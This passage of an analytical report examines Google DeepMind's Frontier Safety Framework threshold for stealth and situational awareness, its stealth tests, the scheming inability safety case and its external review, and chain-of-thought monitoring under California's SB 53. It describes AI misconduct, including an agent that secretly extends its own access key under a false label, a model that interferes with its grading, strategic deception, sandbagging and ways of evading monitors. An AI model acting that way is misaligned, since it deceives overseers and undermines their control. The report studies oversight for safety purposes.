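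But a named level would have forced Google to decide at some point whether monitoring was still enough, and outsiders could have asked what it decided. That judgment is now one part of a broader assessment, so Google could find the overall risk acceptable without ever stating that its monitoring had become inadequate.

### What happens when Gemini reaches the TCL

Google runs a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The main tests are early warning evaluations, which measure how close the model is to each threshold. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities. It repeats the full assessment only if those gains could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance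 staff would accept the remaining risk even from a model above a threshold.

If Gemini has reached the TCL, staff develop safeguards and test how well they work. Google's examples include limiting what the model can do, monitoring with escalation, auditing and alignment training. Staff then assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and repeat this assessment periodically.

A governance body inside Google must find the residual risk acceptable before the company releases the model externally or puts it to high-risk internal use. Further development doesn't need this approval. Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 that a response plan might pause deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.1 has no equivalent sentence about pausing development.

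Google DeepMind defines high-risk internal deployments as uses by its employees that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating ML R&D. In version 3.0, the similar rule for ML R&D thresholds covered "large scale" internal deployments, so the criterion has changed from a deployment's size to its purpose. A single agent that rewrites the company's access controls would now qualify, while thousands of agents doing routine code repairs might not, even though the agent in the earlier example was doing such repairs when it secretly extended its own access key.

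Google ties the full capability assessment to external release, but its staff may use a new model internally before then. High-risk internal use needs approval if the model has reached the TCL, but the framework doesn't clearly require anyone to check this before that use begins.

Google's commitment to chain-of-thought monitoring is also conditional. The company commits to additional safeguards, such as monitoring high-risk deployments, only if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. If it judges the risk already acceptable, the framework allows Gemini to work above the threshold with no human or automated monitoring of its reasoning.

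Google can find the risk acceptable if its safeguards have reduced it enough, or if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would create a material risk of significant harm through misalignment. The second conclusion needs particular caution for a model above this threshold. Such a model is good at discovering facts about its deployment, so it may recognize when it is being tested, which makes its good behavior weaker evidence than the same behavior from a less aware model.

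### How a CCL differs

The combined domain has two CCLs, both concerning AI research. Gemini reaches "acceleration level 1" when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

| | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | ML R&D CCLs |
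|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Alert threshold set slightly earlier | No | Yes |
| Residual risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | Not required | Required |
| Low propensity sufficient on its own to accept deployment risk | Yes | Not stated |
| Recommended security for model weights | No set level | Level 3 or 4 |

The security levels are based on a scale from the research organization RAND, where higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves. Google also refers only to CCLs when it says it aims to inform governments about dangerous models.

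In a safety case, Google must set out the argument that connects its evidence to its conclusion, which helps a reviewer find a weak step. For example, the argument might depend on a monitor that testers had never tried against a model deliberately hiding its reasoning. A residual risk assessment might expose the same weakness, but Google doesn't require it to be an argument that others can check.

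No CCL covers stealth itself. Even if Gemini became far better at evading oversight than the TCL requires, Google would not need a safety case for misalignment while the model stayed below the ML R&D thresholds. A model that capable may usually be an excellent AI researcher too, but training can improve abilities unevenly, and a model that was expert at hacking and concealment could be very dangerous even if it was a mediocre researcher. The framework's cyber CCL would not cover such a model, because it concerns people misusing Gemini to carry out attacks.

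### Crossing the threshold and deceiving Google

The earlier calculation of catastrophic risk multiplied the chance that a model aims to escape oversight (1 in 1,000) by the chance that such a model contributes to a catastrophe (1 in 50). Catching a model deceiving Google mainly changes the first estimate, whereas a model crossing the threshold mainly changes the second, because the threshold concerns what a model with that aim could achieve.

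Suppose new tests show that Gemini is stealthier than Google thought, and the 1 in 50 becomes 1 in 5. The estimated risk then rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. Gemini may now have crossed the TCL, but the deception clause doesn't apply because Gemini hasn't deceived Google outside a test. The July 2025 amendment on danger thresholds, which the final law left out, might have covered this case.

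A model can also deceive Google without reaching the TCL. For example, an older Gemini model that is still large enough to be a frontier model under SB 53 might give a monitor a false explanation to keep a forbidden process running, and the monitor might catch it immediately. Google could reasonably say that this model couldn't significantly undermine human control. The failed attempt could still fall under the deception clause if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, but an attempt by such a weak model is unlikely to do so.

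A model below the TCL might still be dangerous in a poorly protected system. The TCL measures a model's ability to get past basic oversight, which may not be in place everywhere. If an engineer had disabled the logs on an important server, for example, even clumsy deception could succeed and give the model access to systems where it could do serious damage.

A finding that Gemini was above the TCL could strengthen the case for reporting a later deception. Google would struggle to argue that the incident showed no increase in catastrophic risk after its staff had said they couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google might reply that its last assessment had already accounted for this ability, but the incident would be new evidence that Gemini had a propensity to use it, especially if Google had approved deployment because it thought such a propensity very unlikely.

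### Significant harm and catastrophic risk

Google doesn't give figures for "significant" or "severe" harm, whereas SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An incident that caused $300 million in damage would fall below California's threshold, and one that seriously injured 60 people would exceed it, but Google could plausibly classify the harm in both cases as either "significant" or "severe."

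If "severe" means roughly what California means by "catastrophic", the TCL concerns harm below the statutory threshold. Google might argue that deception by a model above the TCL but below every CCL doesn't demonstrate catastrophic risk. That argument is weaker because Google listed the same abilities under severe harm until April 2026, and putting them in a lower tier didn't make models with those abilities any safer.

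SB 53 also covers the risk of a catastrophe, which differs from the harm a model would most likely cause. For example, a model that escaped oversight might be likely to cause $10 million in damage but have a 1 in 200 chance of causing more than $1 billion. Google could reasonably describe the likely harm as significant, but it would still have to consider whether the 1 in 200 chance was a material risk under the law. The statute lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and the TCL is meant to identify models that might be able to do that.

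### Outside assessments of version 3.1

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post giving the personal view of a team member at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, calls the update an overall improvement. It welcomes TCLs because they start risk management before a danger becomes severe. It also praises the clearer account of the risk management process and the stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that reach the misuse CCLs. The post tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet legal requirements, including SB 53.

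The post's main criticism of the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL is that its definition is "notably vague" and leaves unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model had reached it. The post considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right. It also objects that Google promises to involve external experts only "as needed", and that the thin governance section doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

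These criticisms matter more for this TCL than for a threshold with a clear numerical test. A team that wants to release a model and a team that thinks the model is too stealthy could each defend a different reading of the same results under the definition. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. It also says safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, balancing safety with innovation.

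Google's reports on individual models give more detail, which helps outsiders judge how Google applied the threshold to a particular model. The Gemini 4 Argon report, for example, has separate sections on threat models and on the TCL assessment under the heading "Loss of Control". But the framework doesn't specify which tests Google must use or what score would count as crossing the threshold, so Google could make the threshold easier or harder to reach by changing its tests, without changing the definition.

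## Testing Gemini for stealth and situational awareness

Since 2025, Google has assessed its models' stealth and situational awareness with two sets of tests designed by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Five of the original tests measure stealth and eleven measure situational awareness.

### What the tests measure

Each stealth test gives the model an objective to reach without arousing suspicion. In Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works in customer support and tries to resolve as many tickets as it can. It has procedures to follow, and a separate system occasionally checks that it followed them. The test measures how well the model understands these checks and how well it weighs speed against the risk of a penalty.

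The situational awareness tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as an agent running in a particular setting, and act on its conclusions. In Max Tokens, for example, a limit on output length prevents the agent from completing its task, and the agent must recognize that limit as the obstacle and deal with it. As their names suggest, other tests involve logs, approved directories and a disabled tool.

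Both sets of tests measure capability rather than propensity, because the testers give the model its goal. The testers also add software that has the model reason step by step and reflect on its plans. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), nearly all the models compared had 50 attempts.

Google DeepMind normalizes the scores and compares them with human performance. To pass, a model has to succeed reliably. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports results for a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. This model matched human performance on one stealth test, Strategic Rule Breaking, and passed. It approached human performance on another, Cover Your Tracks, but didn't pass, so the pass mark seems to be close to the human score.

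Google's hacking tests use a much looser rule, under which a model solves a challenge if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving a challenge in 50 attempts under this rule (1 − 0.95^50), but it would fail a test that requires reliable success. The stricter rule suits stealth tests if staff would shut a model down the first time they caught it, but it is less suitable if failed attempts go unnoticed, because the model could then keep trying.

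Phuong and colleagues tested the leading models of the time and found no concerning levels of stealth or situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven situational awareness tests.

### The inability argument

Phuong and colleagues built a safety case on these results. It doesn't try to show that Gemini has good intentions, which would be much harder. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming even if it wanted to:

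1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If H stands for the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient situational awareness, the argument is

H → (S and A); not S or not A; therefore not H.

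The logic is valid, so any weakness has to be in the first two steps.

The first step rests on an analysis of how a scheming model inside an AI company could do severe harm. Phuong and colleagues expect three main routes: planting flaws in software (code sabotage), corrupting research (research sabotage) and steering important decisions (decision sabotage). They argue that a model would need some situational awareness to do any of these. They also argue, by analogy with human staff, that it would need stealth. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those few.

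The second step relies on the test results. A scheming model needs both abilities, so Google only has to show that one is missing, which gives the argument a margin for error. Suppose Google estimates a 10% chance that its tests missed sufficient stealth and a 20% chance that they missed sufficient situational awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance that Gemini has both abilities is 2%. But a single cause, such as poor supporting software, could lower both sets of scores. In the worst case, the tests would miss situational awareness whenever they missed stealth, and the chance that Gemini has both abilities would be 10%.

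### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised the argument's clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but concluded that the argument fell well short of what a decision to deploy such a system would require.

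They first looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls, and did not require exceptional skill at concealment.

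Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fall short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike example remains a concern, even though Google could object that both cases were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns scheming. If a catastrophic change can get past ordinary checks by accident, a model could submit a similar change deliberately and pass it off as a mistake. The model would need to know which change to make and have access to make it, but it might not need stealth at the level of top humans.

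Barrett and colleagues also found little support for the analogy with employees. Phuong and colleagues describe their evidence as threat modeling and examples, but Barrett's team found only a short paragraph and no worked cases. AI systems are harder to oversee than employees. They work faster, they can produce more than people can realistically review, and many copies can fail in the same way at once. Human reviewers also get tired of alerts and come to trust automated work too readily.

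The reviewers judged the test results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't reliably stealthy on these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked top human-level stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. A model in real use may have tools, accumulated context and opportunities that the tests don't reproduce. The safety case didn't specify whether its conclusion covered the model alone or the model with these additions, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

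The reviewers also raised the possibility of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Suppose a model that lacks stealth fails a test 95% of the time, while a stealthy model that tries its best fails 5% of the time. A failure is 19 times as likely from the model without stealth, so it is good evidence of inability. But a stealthy model that wants to look harmless could also fail 95% of the time, in which case a failure would not help distinguish it from a model that lacks stealth. The safety case is meant to cover such a model, and the reviewers found no proof that sandbagging was absent.

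Google has some protection against a model failing tests on purpose. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind sampled transcripts from each risk area to look for false failures and bugs in the tests. Those transcripts might reveal deliberate failure if the model reasons openly about it. But the staff relied partly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Gemini model, to sort the transcripts.

Barrett and colleagues also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. Situational awareness makes agents more useful, and stealth depends on planning and creativity, which are valuable in ordinary work. So Google was trying to improve many of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behavior would invalidate it.

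Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it doesn't seem to have published a reply. Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged several weaknesses and still expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They weren't sure whether Google had used the safety case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. It is fairer to judge it as research. It would have been much too weak as the sole basis for giving a model access to critical systems.

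### From a few passes to nearly all

| Model | Results published | Stealth | Situational awareness | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 11 | No concerning level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 | Instrumental reasoning levels not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 | Instrumental reasoning levels not reached |
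| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Near-perfect on three tests that no earlier model consistently solved | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 14 of 15 across both sets | (combined score) | Could not rule out the TCL |

The stealth score appears to drop from two passes to one because the scoring changed. In August 2025, Google DeepMind stopped running one stealth test because earlier models had already solved it, and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too. Counting that assumed pass, Deep Think's one pass in four becomes two in five on the original scale, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same conversion applies to Gemini 3 Pro. Argon's total of 15 also fits the shorter set of four stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests.

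Gemini 3 Pro's totals were unchanged, but it did better than the Gemini 2.5 models on the tests involving logs and approved directories, and much worse on a stealth test called Oversight Pattern. Google DeepMind ran the tests on a similar earlier version and expected the final model to perform about the same. A sharp fall in one score could have many innocent causes, including a change in how the model approaches puzzles. Selective sandbagging would also produce such a fall, so the score alone can't show whether the model was sandbagging.

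Besides testing Gemini 3 Pro's capabilities, outside testers put it in situations where it would benefit from deceiving a user or developer about its actions. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances." Google's experts accepted that such deception could occasionally affect users in real agentic work, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because Gemini 3 Pro wasn't capable enough in stealth and situational awareness. Google was using the inability argument to discount direct evidence of deception.

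Other outside tests of the same model supported that judgment. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could autonomously cause a catastrophe this way while Google used it internally.

Three months later, Gemini's situational awareness had improved markedly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model, in Deep Think mode, had a success rate of almost 100% on three tests, including Max Tokens. Its results on the other tests were inconsistent, which kept it below the alert threshold. At the time, Google relied on what it called a safety buffer. If a model stayed below an alert threshold, Google assumed that no model developed before the next regular round of testing would reach the corresponding critical level.

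Gemini 4 Argon then passed 14 of the 15 tests, eight months after the Gemini 3.1 Pro results. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the TCL, which is enough under the threshold's wording to trigger the extra assessment and approval. The TCL has no earlier alert threshold of its own, so the published record goes from a model that Google considered safely below the old threshold to one that may be above the new one. The reviewers had asked in April how long the inability argument would last, and for Google's strongest models it lasted about six more months at most.

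Stealth and situational awareness are harder to judge in later Gemini 4 models. On November 18, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis. There seems to be no public score for Neon on either capability. Google may not have needed to rerun the full assessment, since its framework requires this only when a later version's gains could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. But a lower price is not evidence of weaker stealth, so unless Google shows otherwise, the cautious assumption is that Neon is about as capable of stealth as Argon.

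### What remains of the inability argument

If the 15 tests are the four for stealth and eleven for situational awareness, Argon must have passed at least three stealth tests and ten situational awareness tests. Google can no longer plausibly argue that Argon lacks basic situational awareness. If the single failure was a stealth test, Google could still argue that Argon falls short of top human-level stealth. That argument would be unconvincing, because the reviewers found only weak evidence of inability in real use even when Gemini 2.5 Pro was failing most of the tests.

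The results don't prove that Argon could do severe harm either. The reviewers' doubts about whether test performance carries over to real use apply to passes as well as failures. Matching a human on a short exercise is much easier than deceiving experienced security staff for months, and a real saboteur would also need access and a workable plan. Google's finding that it "could not rule out" the threshold is therefore accurate.

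The tests can also barely distinguish between models stealthier than Argon. Argon passed 14 of the 15, so a slightly stealthier model and a far stealthier one might both score 15. Google could learn more from longer tests that use its actual monitoring systems, or from measuring how often and how quickly models succeed on the existing tests. The existing tests are still useful for smaller models, which might fail enough of them to support an inability argument, though the reviewers' objections would still apply.

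For Argon, Google has to rely on other arguments. One is that the model lacks a different ability it would need, the ability to automate AI research. In its framework, Google expects misalignment risks to become severe around the thresholds for automating that research. In its Argon report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said people remained involved even as some parts of the work became automated. This argument gives less reassurance about harm that doesn't require research skill, such as a dangerous change to a widely used product.

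Google can also argue that its monitoring would catch misconduct, or that Argon is very unlikely to attempt it. The Argon report includes a broad assessment of loss-of-control risk, with a section on key assumptions. This partly meets the reviewers' request, because outsiders can challenge written assumptions. But Google can't dismiss evidence of deceptive tendencies in Argon as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. If testers found the same "substantial propensity" in Argon, Google would need a different reason to think severe harm unlikely.

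### When Gemini suspects a test

The argument that Argon is unlikely to misbehave depends on tests of its behavior, and evaluation awareness can distort their results. People usually assume that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. If so, tests would give a lower limit on misconduct, because the model would behave at least as badly when it thought it wasn't being tested.

Gemini doesn't follow this pattern reliably. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied three publicly available sets of scenarios in which Gemini often behaves unethically. The first contained 40 workplace tasks that conflict with ethical considerations (400 runs per model). The second was a number-guessing game that Gemini could win by cheating (60 runs per model), and the third tested whether a model facing deletion would resort to blackmail (100 runs per model).

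A second AI model read Gemini's full reasoning and rated, from 0 to 5, how far Gemini treated the scenario as something other than what it appeared to be. The researchers counted 2 or more as clear awareness. In those runs, Gemini's rate of unethical behavior was hardly lower than its overall rate. What mattered more was what Gemini thought the scenario was for:

| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical behavior compared with its overall rate |
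|---|---|
| A trap meant to provoke a safety violation | Lower |
| A test of safety or ethics | Lower |
| A puzzle or test of skill | Higher |
| A simulation or role-play without consequences | Higher |

Gemini's interpretation was sometimes muddled. In one run it described the task as a classic test of AI ethics, but it still manipulated the data and called the puzzle clever.

An invented example shows how this can distort a test in either direction. Suppose Gemini misbehaves in 60% of the situations it takes for puzzles, 5% of those it takes for safety tests and 10% of those it takes for real. In a test where it sees 40% of cases as puzzles, 30% as safety tests and 30% as real, the measured rate is

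0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 28.5%.

That is nearly three times the 10% rate in situations Gemini believes are real. In another test, Gemini believes 5% of cases are puzzles, 80% are safety tests and 15% are real. The measured rate is then 8.5%, slightly below that 10%. Without knowing how Gemini interprets the scenarios, testers can't tell whether they have overestimated or underestimated the danger.

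The researchers chose these scenarios because Gemini's behavior in them was striking, so the findings don't show how often the problem arises elsewhere. They found no direct evidence that Gemini misbehaved because it thought it was solving a puzzle. They considered that explanation plausible, partly because Gemini would gain little by inventing it, since it would fail the test for its actions whatever reason it gave. Even if the explanation is right, the behavior could still be harmful, because a real task inside Google could also look like a puzzle to Gemini.

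A large test can also provide very little evidence if the model often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test cases but voices this suspicion in 950 of them. Finding no misconduct in 1,000 cases would normally put a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the true rate of misconduct. If only the 50 cases without voiced suspicion count, the limit is about 6%. Even those 50 may not be reliable, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

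The stealth and situational awareness tests tell the model what to achieve, so a model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may try harder, as the testers want, but one that recognizes a safety test might hold back. The possibility of holding back casts more doubt on failures than on passes, because a model can fail on purpose but can't reliably succeed at something beyond its ability. Argon's 14 passes are therefore stronger evidence of capability than Gemini 3 Pro's many failures were of inability. Google discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the Argon report's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a deliberate failure would be similarly misleading.

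Testing is only one way to oversee a model. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists audits before deployment, monitoring a model's behavior in use, and investigating incidents afterward. Monitoring and investigation examine what the model did in real work, so they don't depend on the model mistaking a staged scenario for a real one. Google will need to rely on them more as Gemini gets better at recognizing tests.

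### What a pass means under the deception clause

The deception clause's exemption for evaluations covers the stealth tests. A situational awareness test may not involve deception, in which case passing it wouldn't fall under the clause even without the exemption. Argon's 14 passes were therefore not a critical safety incident, and neither was Google's conclusion that it couldn't rule out the TCL.

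The exemption also covers the outside testers' findings of strategic deception, since the testers built their scenarios to see whether Gemini would deceive. The clause might apply if Gemini 3 Pro misled Google's staff in real work to get around a control and if the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

Sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose, is a harder case. In a stealth test, Google asks the model to deceive a fictional overseer, but a model that sandbags deceives Google itself about what it can do. Google uses the result to decide how closely to watch the model, so the deception could reasonably count as subverting monitoring. Google could argue that the exemption applies because the test was designed to elicit covert behavior of every kind. But a test of whether a model can be stealthy isn't obviously designed to show whether it will hide that ability,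 and if it isn't, deliberate failure would fall outside the exemption. Hiding a dangerous ability could also demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, especially if Google had been about to give the model wider access because of its low score.

This would be difficult to prove because a low score looks the same whether the model couldn't do the task or failed on purpose. Google would need other evidence, such as reasoning in which the model planned to fail, or much better performance on the same task in ordinary work.

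Although a pass isn't an incident, Google still has to cover these results in the risk summary it publishes with each new frontier model, because SB 53 counts evading a developer's control as one way a model could cause a catastrophe. The summary need not give the score on each test, so Google could comply without revealing which test Argon failed. That detail would help outsiders considerably, because Google would keep a little of its old argument if Argon failed in stealth, but almost none of it if Argon failed in situational awareness.

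## Reading Gemini's chain of thought to catch deception

Google can no longer show that its strongest Gemini models are unable to scheme, so it needs a way to catch one that tries. It has put much of its effort into reading the models' chains of thought, because reasoning models do much of their planning in text that the developer can record.

### From recorded reasoning to a human reviewer

A second AI model reads an agent's chain of thought and log, then scores the run using instructions on what counts as suspicious. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system raises an alert, and a person reads the run to decide what happened. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), using one frontier AI agent to monitor another in this way is now typical. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that a detection can trigger an automated safeguard, such as blocking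 the action.

In the leap-year example, one version of the agent extended the life of its own access key and labeled the change routine clean-up. The log shows one edited line in a settings file, an ordinary edit for an engineer to make, so a monitor that saw only the actions might score the run 15 out of 100. But the model may also have written in its chain of thought that the key would expire on Friday, that a reviewer would question an extension, and that a dull label would avoid the question. A monitor that could read this might score the run 95, because it could compare what the model planned with what it did and what it told the engineer.

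If the model had extended the key without writing down why, the score would have stayed near 15. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail in cases like this, where the reasoning is the main clue.

An asynchronous monitor reads a run after the agent has acted, while a synchronous monitor checks each action before the software carries it out. Either could give Google evidence of a reportable deception, but only a synchronous monitor could also prevent the damage.

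### What Google monitors

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plan for the agents that Google uses internally. The plan follows the untrusted-insider approach described earlier. Trusted AI systems supervise the agents by reviewing their reasoning, plans and actions, and can block harmful actions. The supervisors can review low-risk, reversible actions afterwards, but must block particularly dangerous ones, such as a major cyberattack, in real time.

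Google DeepMind has built a prototype asynchronous monitor for coding agents. It reviews each agent's run, sends suspicious findings to people, and sorts every flagged event by the kind of attack it resembles. The categories build on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics. By June 2026 Google had analyzed a million coding tasks this way. Most flagged events came from the agent misreading its instructions or pursuing the user's goal too aggressively, not from adversarial intent.

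A month later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind had worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into internally deployed agents. The team was still improving the monitoring's quality, coverage and efficiency. Google also monitors training, which is how it learned that Gemini 4 Argon had tried to interfere with its grading.

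Google has said less about how it monitors Gemini in public use. Its analysis of coding tasks helped it build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark, and the monitor lets staff respond immediately to problems such as accidental data deletion. Google's Argon report also has a section on "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement", but suspending accounts defends against people who misuse Gemini rather than against Gemini itself. There seems to be no public figure for the share of ordinary Gemini conversations in which a monitor reads the chain of thought. Outsiders can't easily estimate it, because users see at most a summary of Gemini's reasoning and Google holds the full text.

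Shah and Flynn name three measures of how well monitoring works, but give no values for them: coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behavior caught) and time to response. Coverage and recall multiply, so a monitor that read 80% of traffic and caught 90% of the deception in it would catch 72% of all deception, assuming deception was equally common in the traffic it didn't read.

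### Why a difficult deception tends to show in writing

When Google DeepMind began serious work on reading chains of thought to catch deception, many researchers thought they were too unreliable to be useful. In several experiments, testers slipped a hint into a question, and the model followed the hint but wrote down a different justification. Shah and Farquhar accept those findings but say such failures tend to occur on easy tasks, where the model can reach its answer without writing anything and then add the text as a rationalization. When a task requires long reasoning, the model has to use the text to get the answer, so the text should be informative.

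*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) argues that a model with a difficult harmful goal must work out its plan in writing to succeed without getting caught. A human reader can then recognize the plan, and an automated monitor can do so about as well and at scale. This only requires the dangerous part of the reasoning to appear in readable form, so the chain of thought doesn't have to describe everything that happens inside the model.

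A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build on the previous one. A model with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back. If a plan requires 5,000 consecutive steps, the model must pass intermediate results through at least about 50 written words or word fragments. Google DeepMind has developed a measure based on this idea, called opaque serial depth, which estimates how well the argument holds for a new type of model. It has applied these ideas to text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

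The argument is strongest for elaborate schemes. To sabotage a research project over several weeks, a model would have to choose where to place the flaws, predict what reviewers would check and keep its story consistent. Extending an access key takes only one edit and one misleading label, and a capable model could probably do both without any written planning. Yet either incident could fall under the deception clause.

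### Experiments for and against

To test the argument against a model that resists monitoring, researchers need tasks that the model can do well only with written reasoning. They then instruct or train it to evade the monitor while still completing the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues ran such tests and found that models could sometimes evade the monitor, but only with significant help from the testers. Without that help, the models of 2025 seemed unlikely to evade a strong monitor. The tests support monitoring as one layer of defense for those models but give little assurance about later ones.

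AISI has since tested Google DeepMind's asynchronous reasoning monitor, which looks for agents deceptively pursuing misaligned goals. AISI found several weaknesses and is helping Google fix them.

A monitor also needs to be able to understand the reasoning. In principle, a model could write all its necessary reasoning in a private shorthand. Gemini writes in ordinary language by default because it learned from human text, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check that this remains true. An AI grader gives each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4. "Legibility" measures whether a person could follow the reasoning, and "coverage" measures whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer.

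The researchers used hard science questions, competition mathematics and puzzles, and graded only the answers the model got right, so that confused reasoning on failed problems would not distort the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage. Qwen3 235B scored lowest of the five models, at 97.3% and 95.3%. To check the grader, the researchers deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% when they encoded the text or replaced its words with nonsense, and coverage scores fell when they removed steps. The grader for the main results was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced similar scores.

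These scores come from a model with no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues describe their method as a complement to adversarial testing and acknowledge that it might overestimate how easy a model is to monitor in practice. The method also doesn't check whether the reasoning matches what the model then does. A model could write a clear, complete plan for a safe answer, get the top score, and then produce a harmful answer.

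A more direct challenge came in October 2026. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for influences that a model left out of its reasoning even though it could not have reached the answer without that reasoning. In one task, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 details about a patient. The researchers removed one detail at a time and sampled about 1,000 chains of thought for each version of a case. If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the rate without it, then the detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

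R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

For example, if a model is right in 500 of 1,000 attempts with the detail and 400 of 1,000 without it, R is 20%. An informative chain of thought should then mention relying on the detail in at least 20% of the correct answers. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it.

In Qwen3-8B, a small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a detail about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never gave either as a reason. A further test held the reasoning fixed and added the missing detail only once the model had settled on an answer, which produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. So the details affected the answers mostly by changing the written reasoning.

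Bürger and colleagues partly accept the necessity argument. They note that monitoring worked perfectly or nearly so in the 2025 tests where the written reasoning was demonstrably necessary. They suspect the difference lies in how much thought the hidden factor itself requires. A patient's sex can sway a model's diagnosis without the model reasoning about it at length, but planning a long sabotage requires many consecutive steps devoted to it. Their own tasks were harmless and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often Gemini would omit a dangerous motive.

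A monitor reading Gemini's chain of thought would probably miss a subtle bias that Gemini never states. For example, if Gemini reviewed the work of other AI agents and was slightly too lenient toward them, the bias could affect thousands of decisions without Gemini ever writing that it wanted to protect them. The monitor would have a much better chance of catching a plan to disable the logs on five servers in a particular order.

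### Models that can do more without writing

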